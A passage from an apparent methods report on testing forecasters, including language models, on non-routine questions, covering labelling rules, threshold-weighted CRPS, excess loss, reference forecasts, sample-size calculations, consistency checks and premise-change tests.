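The labels must come from information that was public on the forecast date. A practical method is to give raters a file of documents from before that date, without the outcome or any model's forecast, and have them check for volatility, precedents and signs of change.

Volatility is the easiest to calculate. Raters can compare recent changes in a series with its changes over several years, and label a question non-routine if the recent ones are, say, more than twice as large. This rule misses breaks that follow a calm period, such as the 2025 jump in turnout for New York's mayoral election after two decades of low turnout.

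Raters should therefore also count comparable past cases, and label a question non-routine if it has fewer than, for example, five. The EU sanctions question would be non-routine because the pattern consisted of four amendments. The New York question would not, because the city had held five mayoral elections since 2001.

Experts' novelty ratings can catch such cases. Each expert reads the file and estimates the chance that the process behind the past pattern has changed or will change before the deadline. In New York, an expert could have pointed to the independent candidate's campaign and the high turnout in the primary. At least two experts should rate each question separately, and the evaluators should report how often the experts agree. Experts may remember how an old question ended, so it is safer to collect the ratings while the question is open.

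The raters should also write down which answer follows if the current level holds and which follows if the current trend continues. The two answers differed in the sanctions case, and without a record of both, evaluators can't later tell level persistence from trend persistence. Evaluators should fix every cutoff before anyone sees the scores, so that they can't try several and publish the one that gives the largest gap.

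In a simulation, researchers can label whole types of question. Merrill and colleagues classed a quantity in their strategy game as "disruptable" if it often declined across the simulated worlds. They did this before examining how capability related to accuracy for each quantity. The label doesn't depend on how any single question turned out, but they seem to have counted declines in the same worlds that they scored. Counting them in separate games would make the labels fully independent of the outcomes.

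### The forecaster's dilemma

Skipping the labelling and scoring only the cases where disaster struck can favour forecasters who overstate the risk. Suppose a crisis has a 5% chance of happening each year. In crisis years, a forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.9025, while one who always says 95% gets 0.0025 (lower is better). Over all years, the first averages 0.0475 and the second 0.8575.

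Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that the same happens with forecasts of quantities. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part, another knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. Lower scores are better.

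| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Knows the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the highest outcomes. This reversal occurs only when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part accounted for most of the variation, the well-informed forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. Outcomes are usually hard to predict under non-routine conditions, so the risk of this reversal is high there.

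Sorting forecasts by outcome also misleads when nobody tries to exploit it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its forecasts only on days when strawberries sell out by midday. Even calibrated forecasts will look too low on those days.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A test can emphasise extreme values without this bias by using the threshold-weighted CRPS, shown in the table's last column:

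twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

This is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(z) for each threshold z. To emphasise high values, evaluators can set w to 1 above some level r and to 0 below it. In the table, r is 1.64, the level that 5% of outcomes exceed. Because the weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome y, every case counts, including those where the outcome stayed below r. Forecasters who exaggerate the chance of high values therefore get a worse score for each false alarm, and an honest forecast still has the best expected score.

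The choice of weights can still decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose an epidemic has an 80% chance of ending at 80 cases and a 20% chance of reaching 900. The cautious forecaster from the earlier example gives 900 cases a 5% chance, while the bold one gives 10,000 cases a 20% chance. If all thresholds above 500 count, the cautious forecaster has an expected score of 73 and the bold one 428. If only thresholds from 500 to 1,000 count, the scores are 73 and 68, and the bold forecaster wins because most of the overshoot no longer counts. A test for overshooting must therefore set no upper limit on the thresholds it counts.

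The weighted score also requires forecasts that describe the upper end. Five quantiles from p10 to p90 don't show how far the last tenth of the probability extends, so evaluators should ask for p95 and p99 as well. They should still report the ordinary CRPS, because a weighted score ignores differences below r. Weighting also doesn't make a small test more powerful. Lerch and colleagues found that when one of two competing forecasts was the true distribution, weighted scores were generally no better at identifying it than the ordinary logarithmic score.

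Threshold weights can't replace the labels, because non-routine conditions don't always lead to extreme outcomes. For example, when a reform stops a hyperinflation, prices end up low compared with the trend. A score that covers only very high prices would miss a forecaster who put too little probability on the reform working.

### Comparing changes in accuracy

Once the questions have labels and scores, the quantity of interest is

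excess loss = (model's non-routine score − model's routine score) − (reference's non-routine score − reference's routine score)

Subtracting the reference's loss removes the effect of the added difficulty. In the background example, the forecaster who always gives 95% has an excess loss of 0.1225 compared with a perfectly calibrated one.

The excess can still mislead when it appears alone. The table compares three forecasters with the calibrated reference.

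| Forecaster | Gap to reference, routine | Gap to reference, non-routine | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 95% | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Always gives 75% | 0.0400 | 0.0225 | −0.0175 |
| Scores 20% worse on everything | 0.0095 | 0.0480 | 0.0385 |

As in the background example, the hedger that always gives 75% looks robust only because its routine forecasts are poor. The forecaster that is 20% worse on everything appears to have a special weakness only because harder questions leave more room for error. Evaluators should therefore publish both gaps and also compare the scores as ratios. The 95% forecaster's results do indicate a specific weakness, because its score equals the reference's in the routine group but is 51% worse in the non-routine group.

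### What each reference can show

Testing whether the weakness is specific to machines requires a comparison with skilled humans who answer the same questions at the same time, which ForecastBench's superforecasters did not. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The extrapolation would be especially doubtful for non-routine questions, because it would have to estimate how people in 2024 would have handled a situation that hadn't yet arisen.

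Even a fair comparison with human forecasters can't show that a model's forecasts are good. If the model and the people assign the same high probability to a pattern continuing and it breaks, the model's excess loss relative to people is zero, although both may have forecast badly.

A market price is a free reference that reflects current news and is hard to beat. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown. But if a model copies the price, its accuracy will rise and fall with the market's, and its excess loss will be close to zero however well or badly it forecasts on its own. Good Judgment suspects that many entrants on ForecastBench look up live prices, so a test should hide prices from the model. Prices may also be less accurate for unusual questions that attract few traders. The model would then look better in the non-routine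 group because the reference is worse there.

A rule that assumes no change can be applied to any series, including simulated ones and those from before prediction markets existed. But it is a poor standard of accuracy because it fails by design when a pattern breaks. The forecaster who always gives 95% follows such a rule, so would show no excess loss when compared with it. The rule is more useful for diagnosis. If a model's score worsens as much as the rule's from routine to non-routine questions, the model may simply be assuming that past patterns will continue. Evaluators need two versions of the rule, one that assumes the level will stay the same and one that assumes the trend will continue.

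### Estimating competence by question type

A model can be less accurate than the reference and still know something that the reference doesn't. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, measured this for nine sources of questions, including prediction markets, groups of human forecasters and economic databases. An external forecast g already existed for each question, from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. A language model gave its own forecast f without seeing g or searching the web. In the simplest case, the combined forecast is

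g + λ(f − g), where the best λ = E[(f − g)(y − g)] / E[(f − g)²]

The weight λ on the model's forecast is positive if that forecast tends to differ from the external one in the right direction. If a market puts the probability of an interest-rate cut at 70% and the model puts it at 55%, a λ of 0.2 produces a combined forecast of 67%.

Tiwari and colleagues tested four models from the gpt-oss and Llama families on 4,974 resolved questions. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, compared with 0.0757 for the recalibrated external forecasts. Combining all four models with the external forecasts still improved the score to 0.0732. They estimated the weights separately for each source, using earlier questions. The improvement was 0.0048 on the forecasting platform INFER but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the interval included zero. Among markets and crowds, the models' total weight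 fell from 0.20 where the fewest people took part to 0.03 where the most did.

The same method could use routine and non-routine labels in place of sources. A lower λ in the non-routine group would mean the model's disagreements with the market are less useful there. Sources are only a rough substitute for such labels, since each contains both kinds of question. The weights also come from past results, so they could mislead after a regime change. Tiwari and colleagues limit errors in small groups by shifting each group's weights towards the overall ones. A group needs 50 resolved questions before its own estimate counts for half.

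Tiwari and colleagues' final check also shows how many events such a test needs. On 1,173 later questions about 947 separate events, the improvement was 0.0023, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049. They calculate that they would have needed about 1,800 events, and they don't treat the result as confirmation.

### Why averages hide the loss, and how many questions a test needs

Suppose that 5% of questions are non-routine, and that the predicted events happen 95% of the time on routine questions but 60% of the time on non-routine ones. A forecaster that gives 95% to every question has an overall Brier score of 0.95 × 0.0475 + 0.05 × 0.3625 = 0.0633. One that gives 95% to routine questions and 60% to non-routine ones scores 0.0571. The first forecaster's overconfidence adds 0.1225 to its score on non-routine questions but only 0.0061 to its overall score. A system without this overconfidence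 would rank lower overall if it scored 0.0065 worse on routine questions.

To detect the full excess, evaluators need enough questions from the non-routine group. The number depends on how much the difference between the two forecasters' scores varies from question to question. When the pattern continues, which happens 60% of the time, the 95% forecaster scores 0.0025 and the calibrated one 0.16. When it breaks, they score 0.9025 and 0.36. The 95% forecaster therefore does better on most questions and worse on average. The difference has a mean Δ of 0.1225 and a standard deviation σ of 0.343. Tiwari and colleagues use a standard rule for the sample size:

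n = (2.8σ / Δ)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The result is about 62 independent questions. If the weakness is milder, and the forecaster gives 80% instead of 95%, the excess is 0.04 and the test needs about 190 questions. Labelling errors also raise the number needed, from 62 to about 90 if three in ten of the questions labelled non-routine are really routine and both forecasters treat them as routine.

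These figures assume independent questions, but one shock can decide many questions. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per shock and ρ is the correlation between the score differences of questions that share a shock. With ten questions per shock and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the test needs about 340 questions from 34 shocks.

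| Questions per shock | Questions needed | Shocks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 3 | 123 | 41 |
| 10 | 340 | 34 |
| 100 | 3,100 | 31 |

Adding more than a few questions per shock hardly helps. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, so evaluators should estimate the actual correlation from a pilot and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole shocks.

A "shock" is any separate situation that the raters labelled non-routine, whether or not the pattern then broke. In the example, the pattern breaks in about 14 of the 34 shocks. A team that finds three shocks a month could collect 34 in about a year, but only for an overall result. Separate results for regime changes, trend reversals and events with few precedents would each need a sample of this size.

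Existing comparisons are much smaller. Metaculus's spring contest between professionals and bots had 99 questions, and BTF-2 has 1,417. If 5% of the questions were non-routine, the contest would have only about five such questions and BTF-2 about 71. But BTF-2's all come from the same few months, and many may depend on the same events.

Even 34 shocks may be too few when a test covers many models. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent points out that with enough evaluations, some AI system will beat the human score by chance. Chance can also make a model appear to have a weakness. If 20 models have no special weakness, testing each at the 5% level will still produce a significant difference for one of them on average. In numeric forecasts, a single overshoot of millions can dominate the average error and make the sample-size rule unreliable,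 so evaluators should also publish the median error and the error on a logarithmic scale.

### Checking whether related forecasts agree

Some checks are cheaper because they don't require waiting for outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models about logically related events and tested whether the probabilities fit together. Their ten checks include these:

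- An event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 1.
- P(A) × P(B if A) must equal P(A and B).
- P(A) must equal P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B).

They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% for two opposite outcomes add up to 110% and give a score of about 0.01, the paper's limit for failing a check. Forecasts of 95% and 15% have the same total but give about 0.03, because errors near 0% and 100% count for more. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the limit on more than half of the opposite pairs.

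The check for conditional probabilities was the most informative. Across the models, its violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The correlations for a general knowledge test were 0.55 and 0.38. The opposite-pairs check was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

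The last check in the list would suit the Argentine peso question. Evaluators could ask a model for the chance of a good election result for the government, the chance of an 8% fall in the peso after a good result, and the chance of that fall after a bad one. If the model gave the figures assumed earlier (65%, 25% and 95%), its overall forecast would have to be about 50% to be consistent. A forecast of 85% would fail the check, and evaluators would know this before the election.

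Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, and a forecaster who ignores breaks can pass the peso check by giving 85% whatever the election result. Paleka and colleagues also built a system that adjusted its forecasts to remove inconsistencies. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks they were adjusted for, but not reliably more accurate.

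### Changing one premise

Evaluators can detect that forecaster by changing a fact that should matter and asking the question again. For the EU sanctions question, one version of the documents could describe the September package as a comprehensive overhaul, and another as a partial update with more measures to follow. A forecaster who understands why the Council acts should give a clearly lower probability of a new amendment in the first version. If an agent gives 95% in both, it isn't using the fact, even if its rationale mentions it.

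A third version should change something irrelevant, such as the name of a spokesperson, to measure how much the forecast moves when it shouldn't. Each version needs several runs because models' answers vary. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, about ten runs per version are enough to detect a shift of 10 points with 80% power. A team could therefore test dozens of situations in the time a single live question takes to resolve.

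The altered documents must agree with each other, and the agent can't have web access, because it would find the true version. Famous events are unsuitable because the model may remember what really happened. Recent or invented situations work better.

A forecast can also shift in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Moving from 95% to 85% may be far too little if the overhaul made another amendment unlikely. Experts who read the same two versions can supply a range of reasonable shifts. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the correct shift by running both versions many times.
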